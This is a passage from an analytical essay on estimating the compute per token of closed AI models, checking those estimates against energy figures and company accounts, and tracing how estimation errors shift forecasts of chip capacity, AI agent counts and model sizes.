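Real chips fall short of these ideal times. Epoch AI adjusted its model to match 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same core design as K2.6. In the best fit, chips reached 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These adjustments cut the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000. The rack would also read 3.2 million input tokens a second. At 64 billion FLOPs each, these 3.6 million tokens a second require 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 32 percent of the rack's peak for 4-bit numbers. The 30 percent in the Google example comes from this figure.

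The test runs are good evidence of how fast chips can serve a known model, although the largest runs used far fewer chips than a full rack. They don't tell us anything about closed models, and Epoch AI stresses that its results depend on using Kimi K2.6 to represent those models. Its only clue to how they compare with K2.6 is price, and GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot AI charges close to cost for K2.6, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run. It concludes only that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than K2.6.

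Epoch AI assumes that Google processes eight input tokens for every output token. Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second would then include about 130 million output tokens, less than 1 percent of what the chips could generate with the shortest requests. Epoch AI also cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, and says the chips could handle this load "at least in our short- and medium-context settings".

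That caution about long requests seems to come from comparing different units. The 5 billion figure covers all tokens processed, while the capacity of 500 million for long requests covers only output tokens. If all the world's requests had 128 input tokens for each output token, 5 billion tokens would include only about 39 million output tokens, a thirteenth of the capacity.

The argument that inference capacity will run short is based on growth in token use and potential demand from coding agents. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for a model of fixed size grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, while token counts at Google and across the industry had been growing about tenfold. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times the capacity for the longest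 requests. Google's API traffic has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 4.6 in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

### From FLOPs to watt-hours

Energy figures offer a possible check on FLOP estimates, since companies have published a few of them. In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated the electricity that ChatGPT used to answer a typical question with GPT-4o, its main model at the time:

1. The model has 100 billion active parameters, so each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs.
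2. An answer of 500 tokens takes 10¹⁴ FLOPs.
3. An H100 at its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s would need 0.1 seconds for this. At 10 percent utilisation, it needs about one second.
4. Each chip, with its share of the server and data centre, draws up to 1,500 watts and averages 70 percent of that. One second takes 1,050 watt-seconds, or about 0.3 watt-hours.

Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 watt-hours was a tenth of the widely quoted 3 watt-hours that Alex de Vries published in 2023. De Vries had assumed older chips and much longer conversations, with 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Epoch AI's assumptions also tended to be high. For example, it assumed longer replies than the average in a large collection of chatbot conversations, which was under 270 tokens. Other plausible assumptions gave results from about 0.1 to 4 watt-hours.

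The utilisation rate came from the price of an open model. At a rent of $2 an hour, an H100 running at its full 8-bit speed could generate a million tokens with Llama 3.1 405B for 22 cents. Hosts charged an average of $3.50 per million tokens, 16 times as much. If they made no profit and chips were their only significant cost, utilisation was about 6 percent. Epoch AI rounded this to 10 percent but applied it to the H100's 16-bit peak, which is half the 8-bit peak. Against the 16-bit peak, the hosts' utilisation was about 13 percent, so 10 percent is reasonable.

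Three later figures are close to Epoch AI's. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In August, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app. Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours from open models.

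| Source | Watt-hours | Type of query | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 0.3 | GPT-4o answer of 500 tokens | Chips, servers and data-centre overhead, all estimated |
| Altman | 0.34 | "Average" ChatGPT query | Not stated |
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 | "Median" Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | Measured chips, host computers, idle machines and overhead |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 | 500 tokens in, a median of 300 out | Servers and overhead, but not idle machines |

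### Different definitions behind similar numbers

Altman's figure has no published method, and Elsworth and colleagues object that it can't be compared with other figures because OpenAI didn't explain what it covers. As an average for all of ChatGPT, it should include reasoning models and long documents as well as short questions to GPT-4o.

Google's figure comes from measured power and is the average energy per prompt of a single model. To choose that model, Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt and finds the one that serves the median prompt in that ranking. The figure is therefore not the median energy of individual prompts, and the energy used by models higher in the ranking doesn't affect it. Google chose this method because a small share of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, which would raise an ordinary average.

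The result also depends on what Google counts. The AI chips used 0.14 of the 0.24 watt-hours. When Google counted only the chips, and only in its most efficient data centres, the figure fell to 0.10 watt-hours, a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o.

The date of the comparison matters even more. Google reports that the energy for its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, mostly because of changes to its models, so the figure for May 2024 must have been about 8 watt-hours. An outside estimate of 0.3 watt-hours, which is about right for May 2025, would have looked far too low a year earlier.

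The Microsoft estimate and Altman's are further apart than 0.31 and 0.34 suggest, because Microsoft's is a median and Altman's is an average. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries a day would take 0.73 gigawatt-hours, an average of 0.73 watt-hours per query. That includes an extra 31 percent for uneven demand, spare machines and networking, without which the average is about 0.56. Their simulated average is therefore between 1.6 and 2.1 times Altman's figure, depending on whether his includes spare capacity. If a tenth of the queries were long reasoning tasks, the simulated average would rise to about 1.7 watt-hours.

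### Why similar energy doesn't mean similar FLOPs

Even if all four figures had the same definition, they wouldn't confirm Epoch AI's 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. Energy depends on the length of the answer, the FLOPs per token and the utilisation together, so errors in these can cancel. With Epoch AI's assumptions about chips and power, very different versions of GPT-4o would all use exactly 0.34 watt-hours per answer:

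| Active parameters | Output tokens | Utilisation needed for 0.34 watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 270 | 1.6% |
| 100 billion | 500 | 8.7% |
| 200 billion | 500 | 17% |

The top row's model size is based on the GPT-4 leak and Erdil's estimate that GPT-4o was an eighth as large, and its length is based on the average chatbot reply. The bottom row treats GPT-4o as a dense model with 200 billion parameters. FLOPs per token differ almost sixfold between the two rows.

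Large mixture-of-experts models can have even lower utilisation than 1.6 percent, so that figure is not implausibly low. The estimates by Oviedo and colleagues for individual open models show that energy use follows FLOPs only loosely. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | FLOPs per token | Median watt-hours per query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 billion | 0.63 |
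| Llama 3.1 70B | 140 billion | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 billion | 0.39 |

Of the three models, DeepSeek-R1 needs the fewest FLOPs per token but uses the most energy. If an analyst knew only that a closed model used 0.3 watt-hours for the same kind of query, scaling from DeepSeek-R1 would give an estimate of 35 billion FLOPs per token, while scaling from Llama 3.1 405B would give more than 600 billion.

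How a service runs a model can affect energy use per query as much as the choice of model does. For Llama 3.1 70B, Oviedo and colleagues list measurements from 0.04 to about 1 watt-hour per query, after adjusting for number formats, even though the model needs 140 billion FLOPs per token at both ends of that range. The highest measurement comes from a benchmark that handles one request at a time.

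The estimates also share some of their inputs. Epoch AI and the Microsoft team both assume that servers draw about 70 percent of their maximum power, a figure both apparently took from the same Microsoft measurements. The Microsoft team also relied on a guess about GPT-4o's size when choosing its models, so its result can't confirm that guess.

Energy figures rule out some high estimates. With Epoch AI's power assumptions again, an H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs on 0.34 watt-hours, or 2.3 trillion FLOPs per token for a 500-token answer. A dense model with GPT-4's leaked 1.8 trillion parameters would need 3.6 trillion FLOPs per token, so it couldn't have produced answers of that length with that much energy on those chips. But this upper limit is more than 11 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, and the energy figures don't set a lower limit.

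### What company accounts add

Spending would be a better check if a company published both its inference costs and its token counts. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing in October 2026 gives neither token volumes nor revenue and costs per token. The filing also omits how much of its contracted computing capacity Anthropic is using. Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to require such figures, with a common definition of a token, much as oil companies must report barrels produced and the cost per barrel.

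The accounts do show that compute spending is a poor substitute for a token count. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of the year and revenue of $16.286 billion for the same period. Strauss and O'Reilly give growth rates for each quarter. If their "compute costs" are the same expense, it was about 72 percent of revenue in the first quarter, 48 percent in the second and 58 percent in the third.

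Much of this movement has little to do with the compute needed for each token. Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it pays for chips whether or not customers use them. In the third quarter it also spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. An analyst who divided spending by a standard chip rental price would therefore overestimate the amount of computation.

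For OpenAI, Epoch AI gives a separate figure for inference. Drawing on press reports, it estimates that the company spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024 and about $5 billion on research and training. Treating the whole $6.8 billion as inference would overstate inference spending almost fourfold. The numbers come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. They presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

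This allows a rough test of the GPT-4o estimate. Epoch AI calculated that each question takes about one second of H100 time, and cited a report that ChatGPT users sent a billion messages a day. That traffic would keep about 12,000 H100s busy. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost about $200 million a year, about one-ninth of OpenAI's reported inference bill.

The bill also covers API customers, reasoning models, long documents, images and idle chips, which could explain the whole gap. But ChatGPT probably had fewer than a billion messages a day for much of 2024, which would widen the gap. If half of the $1.8 billion was spent on ordinary ChatGPT messages, each would have cost more than four times what Epoch AI's estimate implies. More FLOPs per token, longer answers or lower utilisation could account for the higher cost, but we can't tell which from the bill.

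## How far do errors in the estimate move a forecast?

Energy figures and company accounts leave a wide range for FLOPs per token, and a forecaster who picks a number from that range carries that number's error into the forecast. A fivefold error is serious for someone counting the chips a service needs today, but less so for someone predicting when companies will have enough chips, because the supply is growing so fast.

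### Combining the errors

An estimate for a closed mixture-of-experts model multiplies its total size by its active share, and perhaps by an allowance for long prompts. Suppose the size could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, which is about the error that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives for its size estimates. Suppose the active share could also be wrong by a factor of 3. With a middle guess of 5.2 percent, the share would then range from 1.7 to 16 percent, which includes the large open models and the 15 percent in the GPT-4 leak. Finally, suppose the allowance could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is how much attention multiplies the average compute per token over a 98,000-token prompt for Llama 3.1 405B.

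If all three errors point the same way, the estimate is off by 3 × 3 × 1.5, or 13.5. Independent errors would usually offset each other to some extent. To combine them, an analyst squares their logarithms, adds the squares and takes the square root:

- Size: log₁₀ 3 = 0.477, squared 0.228
- Share: the same, 0.228
- Context: log₁₀ 1.5 = 0.176, squared 0.031
- Sum: 0.487, with a square root of 0.698
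- Combined error: 10^0.698, or about a factor of 5

A central estimate of 200 billion FLOPs per token would then have a range of 40 billion to 1 trillion, or 15 billion to 2.7 trillion in the worst case.

Dropping the context error lowers the combined error only from a factor of 5 to a factor of 4.7. Better knowledge of the active share helps more. If the analyst is confident that the share lies between 3 and 9 percent, the combined error falls to a factor of 3.6. But the outside correction to GPT-5.5's size had an interval of a factor of 5.7 each way, and using that interval raises the combined error to a factor of about 8.

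Errors in size and active share probably aren't independent. An analyst who looks for an open model of about the guessed size tends to get a lower active share when the guess is larger. A guess of 235 billion parameters leads to Qwen3-235B-A22B and 44 billion FLOPs per token, while a guess of 1 trillion leads to Kimi K2 and 64 billion. The second guess is more than 4 times the first but raises the compute estimate by a factor of less than 1.5.

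The two errors can also reinforce each other, as when an analyst deliberately errs on the high side at every step, which Epoch AI did for GPT-4o. A correlation of 0.5 between the two logarithmic errors would raise the combined factor from 5 to 7, and a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 3.2. Leaving out attention always makes the estimate too low, so an analyst should correct for this context error instead of treating it as random.

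Errors that several models share distort a company's total more than separate errors do. If a company runs ten models and the analyst makes a separate mistake about each, much of the error averages out in the sum. An error common to all ten doesn't average out, such as one from assuming the same active share for every model or scaling all their sizes from the GPT-4 leak.

### From a factor to a number of years

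When compute grows at a steady rate, an error in its level amounts to a delay or a head start:

years = log(error) / log(annual growth)

The growth rate depends on what the forecast is about. In November 2026, Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reported that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Capacity for running software agents has grown faster, by a factor of 4.6 in one year, according to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

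| What is growing | Growth per year | 3× error | 5× error | 10× error | 13.5× error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 | 1.0 years | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| World AI computing capacity | 3.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Capacity for running agents | 4.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

If spending grows fourfold a year, someone who overestimates FLOPs per token by a factor of 5 will predict that Anthropic can serve a given amount of text about 14 months later than it really can. Compute grows faster than spending, though, because a dollar buys more computation each year. If hardware improves by 27.5 percent a year per dollar, fourfold growth in spending means about 5.1-fold growth in compute, and a tenfold error shifts the forecast by 1.4 years instead of 1.7.

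An error in the estimate can move a forecast much further when demand is growing too. If the forecast is of when demand for tokens will overtake supply, the shift in years is the logarithm of the error divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the two annual growth rates. With Epoch AI's growth rates of 3.4 for supply and about 10 for demand, the ratio is 2.9, so a fivefold error in capacity moves the date by 1.5 years. If demand grew only 4.6-fold a year, as Google's API traffic recently did, the ratio would be 1.35 and the same error would move the date by more than five years.

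### Wrong levels and wrong trends

An estimate that is always too high by the same factor still gives the right growth rate, because the factor cancels when one year's estimate is divided by another's. If the factor changes between those years, the calculated growth rate includes that change as well as the real growth.

The move from dense models to mixture-of-experts models has already had this effect. OpenAI released GPT-4 two years and nine months after GPT-3, and its leaked total parameter count is ten times as large. Estimating FLOPs per token as twice the total parameters for both models, as Saxon and colleagues did, gives growth by a factor of 2.3 a year. With GPT-4's leaked active parameter count instead, the estimate rises from 350 billion FLOPs per token to 560 billion, a factor of only 1.2 a year.

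Assuming a fixed active share for mixture-of-experts models causes the same problem. Take an invented company whose main model grows from 1 trillion to 5 trillion parameters in three years while its active share falls from 15 to 3 percent:

| | 2023 | 2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 5 trillion | 1.71 |
| True FLOPs per token | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1.00 |
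| Estimate assuming 15% active | 300 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.71 |
| Estimate assuming 3% active | 60 billion | 300 billion | 1.71 |

Both analysts find that compute per token grew 71 percent a year, when it didn't grow at all. The analyst who assumed 3 percent is less likely to notice the error, because a check against the 2026 model would confirm the estimate. If both extend their trends to 2029 and the true figure stays at 300 billion, that analyst will be too high by a factor of 5, and the other by a factor of 25. If compute grows fourfold a year, those errors equal 1.2 and 2.3 years of growth.

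Real models can become more or less sparse as they grow. From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, total parameters grew 2.4-fold but active parameters only 1.3-fold, so assuming that a fixed share of parameters is active would exaggerate the growth in compute. The same assumption would slightly understate the growth from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, where total parameters grew 2.8-fold and active parameters 3.25-fold. The formula 24 × L × d² underestimates growth for both pairs and gives none for the DeepSeek pair.

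Hardware can also produce a false trend. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity with 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power. Dividing the world's FLOP/s by a fixed FLOPs per token would have predicted only 2.6-fold growth, even with a perfect estimate of the model.

### GATE's digital workers

Some forecasts depend less on FLOPs per token than one would expect. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could automate the economy, represents work as a range of tasks from easiest to hardest. For each task, the number of "digital workers" is the computing power assigned to it divided by the computing power one worker needs.

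| Quantity in GATE | Default | Range | Source of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for running AI at the start of 2025, per year | 10²⁸ FLOPs | 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ | Estimates of the world's AI chips, cut by a factor of ten |
| Compute for one worker on the easiest task, per year | 10¹⁵ FLOPs | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Early software for reading printed characters |
| Increase from the easiest task to the hardest | 10⁹ | 10⁷ to 10¹¹ | A guess at the human brain's computing power |

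None of these comes from a language model. The first worker reads 20 characters a second, using about a million FLOPs per character. The last needs 10²⁴ FLOPs a year, which is Carlsmith's estimate for the brain raised by one or two orders of magnitude. For comparison, Kimi K2 writing 50 tokens a second continuously for a year would use about 10²⁰ FLOPs, not counting the text it reads. That is a ten-thousandth of GATE's figure for the hardest task, and corresponds to a task slightly past the middle of the range.

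GATE's requirements aren't fixed either, because a model with too little training for a task can make up for it with more inference compute, by default up to 100,000 times as much. Replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes two orders of magnitude of extra inference compute.

Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction for the hardest task. If compute grew fourfold a year, an error that large would move the forecast by 3.3 years, nearly three times as far as a fivefold error would. Better estimates for closed models would therefore barely improve GATE's forecasts unless a language model first replaced the brain as the standard for hard tasks.

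### How many AI workers could the chips run?

Other forecasts count how many copies of a particular model could run, so they depend heavily on its compute per token. *counting agis* quotes an estimate that OpenAI could have run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each at ten words a second, on the chips that trained it. At 0.75 words per token, that is 4 million tokens a second in total.

*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, repeats SemiAnalysis's figure of around 25,000 NVIDIA A100s for GPT-4's training. Those chips have a combined peak of about 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At the leaked 560 billion FLOPs per token, running 300,000 copies of GPT-4 would take 29 percent of that peak, an optimistic but possible utilisation. If GPT-4 were dense, the same number of copies would take 185 percent. At 10 percent utilisation, the chips could run only about 100,000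 copies of the leaked design.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million superintelligent AIs on 6 percent of its compute, each thinking at 500 words a second. Together they would generate about 670 million tokens a second, a higher rate than Google's models handled through its API in the third quarter of 2026. If arithmetic limits speed and the true FLOPs per token are five times what the forecast assumes, the same number of AIs would need 30 percent of the company's compute, or the company could run 200,000 copies on the original 6 percent.

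Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, begin with memory chips, which they regard as the bottleneck in production. They use projected shipments for 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many NVIDIA GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could make, then multiply by the number of agents each GB300-equivalent chip could run at once.

| Model the agents use | Agents running at once | Equivalent full-time workers |
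|---|---|---|
| Today's most capable models | 33 to 171 million | 140 to 700 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 1.9 billion | about 8 billion |

The range for the most capable models comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The last column is larger because agents can work all 168 hours of the week. That column compares only hours, because agents can work much faster than people and the quality of their work varies.

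Switching from the most capable models to DeepSeek-V4-Pro multiplies the number of agents by between 11 and 58. If agent capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, that difference shifts the forecast by 1.6 to 2.7 years, more than most errors in estimating chip supply could. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 98 billion FLOPs per token, so if compute per token explained the whole gap, the most capable models would need between 1.1 and 5.6 trillion FLOPs per token.

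It probably doesn't explain the whole gap. One of Epoch AI's inputs is the cost of an agent-hour, which for a closed model may include an unknown profit. Agents on different models may also use different numbers of tokens per hour. The range of 1.1 to 5.6 trillion is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

The same report's revenue figures are less sensitive to the model. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the chips, serving paying customers at current prices, would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The top of that range is only about twice the bottom, although the number of agents varies fivefold. This is probably because an agent that needs more computing power also sells for more per hour, so part of the error cancels when price is multiplied by quantity.

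### Model sizes up to 2031

A projection posted on an online forum in 2026 works out future model sizes from training budgets. If r is the best ratio of training tokens to active parameters, the 6 × N × D rule turns a budget of C FLOPs into a number of active parameters:

N = √(C / 6r)

The post assumes 120 training tokens per active parameter for models that activate an eighth of their parameters, and 240 for models that activate a thirtieth. At the first ratio, its 2026 training budget of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs gives a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters and about 10 trillion in total. The post then checks whether that year's chips have enough memory to serve such a model at a reasonable speed.

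| Year | Training compute | Active share | Active parameters | Total parameters | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1/8 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1/30 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 16 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1/30 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 96 trillion |

Total size grows 140-fold in five years, while compute per token grows 37-fold. Estimating the 2031 model's compute from its total size and the 2026 active share would give 350 trillion FLOPs per token, almost four times the post's figure.

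Model size N grows with the square root of training compute C, so a tenfold overestimate of C inflates N only 3.2-fold, as long as there is enough text to train on. The post assumes that companies have 200 trillion different tokens and will run short in 2027. It splits the shortfall evenly between repeating text and enlarging the model, so from then on N grows with C^0.75 and a tenfold error in C becomes a 5.6-fold error in N.

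The starting point is also uncertain, because the assumed active share of one eighth is above the usual range for large open models. Applying the post's rule for a share of one thirtieth to the 2026 budget would give 28 trillion total parameters but 29 percent fewer FLOPs per token. A forecast of total size is therefore not a reliable forecast of inference compute, since changing one assumption can move the two in opposite directions.

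Training budgets for closed models are estimates too. When an analyst computes them as 6 × active parameters (N) × training tokens (D), a threefold error in N becomes a threefold error in training compute, and D is usually a guess as well. Training compute can at least be estimated a second way, from the number of chips and how long they ran. In GATE, Epoch AI uses hardware details and benchmark scores to estimate that the largest training run as of the start of 2025, for Google's Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, with a range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Estimates can still differ widely. The Transformer article mentions a training run by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that some people put at 10²⁷ FLOPs and others at nearer 10²⁶.

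### Was the 2024 forecast right?

In December 2024, Erdil thought leading models had shrunk to a few hundred billion parameters. He gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, those corresponding to GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and about a 60 percent chance that frontier models would then grow by less than a factor of ten over three years.

He expected customers' budgets to limit model sizes. He estimated that a model 50 times the size of GPT-4 would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens, and that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer would give better results for the same money.

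The first forecast should have been resolved in 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but nobody outside the companies can check it without official model sizes. According to Epoch AI's analysis, reported by Transformer, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. This is only weak evidence about whether GPT-5 is larger than GPT-4, since a company can reduce pretraining compute by using either fewer tokens or fewer parameters.

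The best evidence in Erdil's favour is the first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which estimated GPT-5 at 4.1 trillion parameters, more than twice GPT-4's leaked 1.8 trillion. But the outside correction cut the same test's estimate for GPT-5.5 by a factor of 6.5, and a cut that large would leave GPT-5 with about 630 billion. Comparing the test's estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-4 removes some of this error, because a bias that changes both by the same factor cancels. The first version makes GPT-5 six times as large as GPT-4, but it also makes GPT-4 far smaller than the leak does, so it's unclear how reliable the ratio is.

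Musk's remarks about Grok also support the forecast, since they imply about 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and Grok 4. The recall test gives only a weak lower bound for Claude Sonnet 4. The forecast is about "most" models, with no list of which ones count, so including smaller models such as Sonnet alongside the flagships could change the answer even if every size were public. The forecast is more likely right than wrong for the flagships, but it can't be scored.

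The second forecast runs until about mid-2028. It conflicts with the forum projection, in which the largest models grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2028. The two differ less in compute per token than in total parameters. Erdil's hypothetical model has GPT-4's proportions, so it would activate about 14 trillion of its roughly 90 trillion parameters. The projection's 240-trillion-parameter model activates 7.9 trillion, so it would need little more than half as many FLOPs per token. If such a model appears, Erdil's forecast about size could be wrong even if he is right that customers won't pay for much more compute per token.
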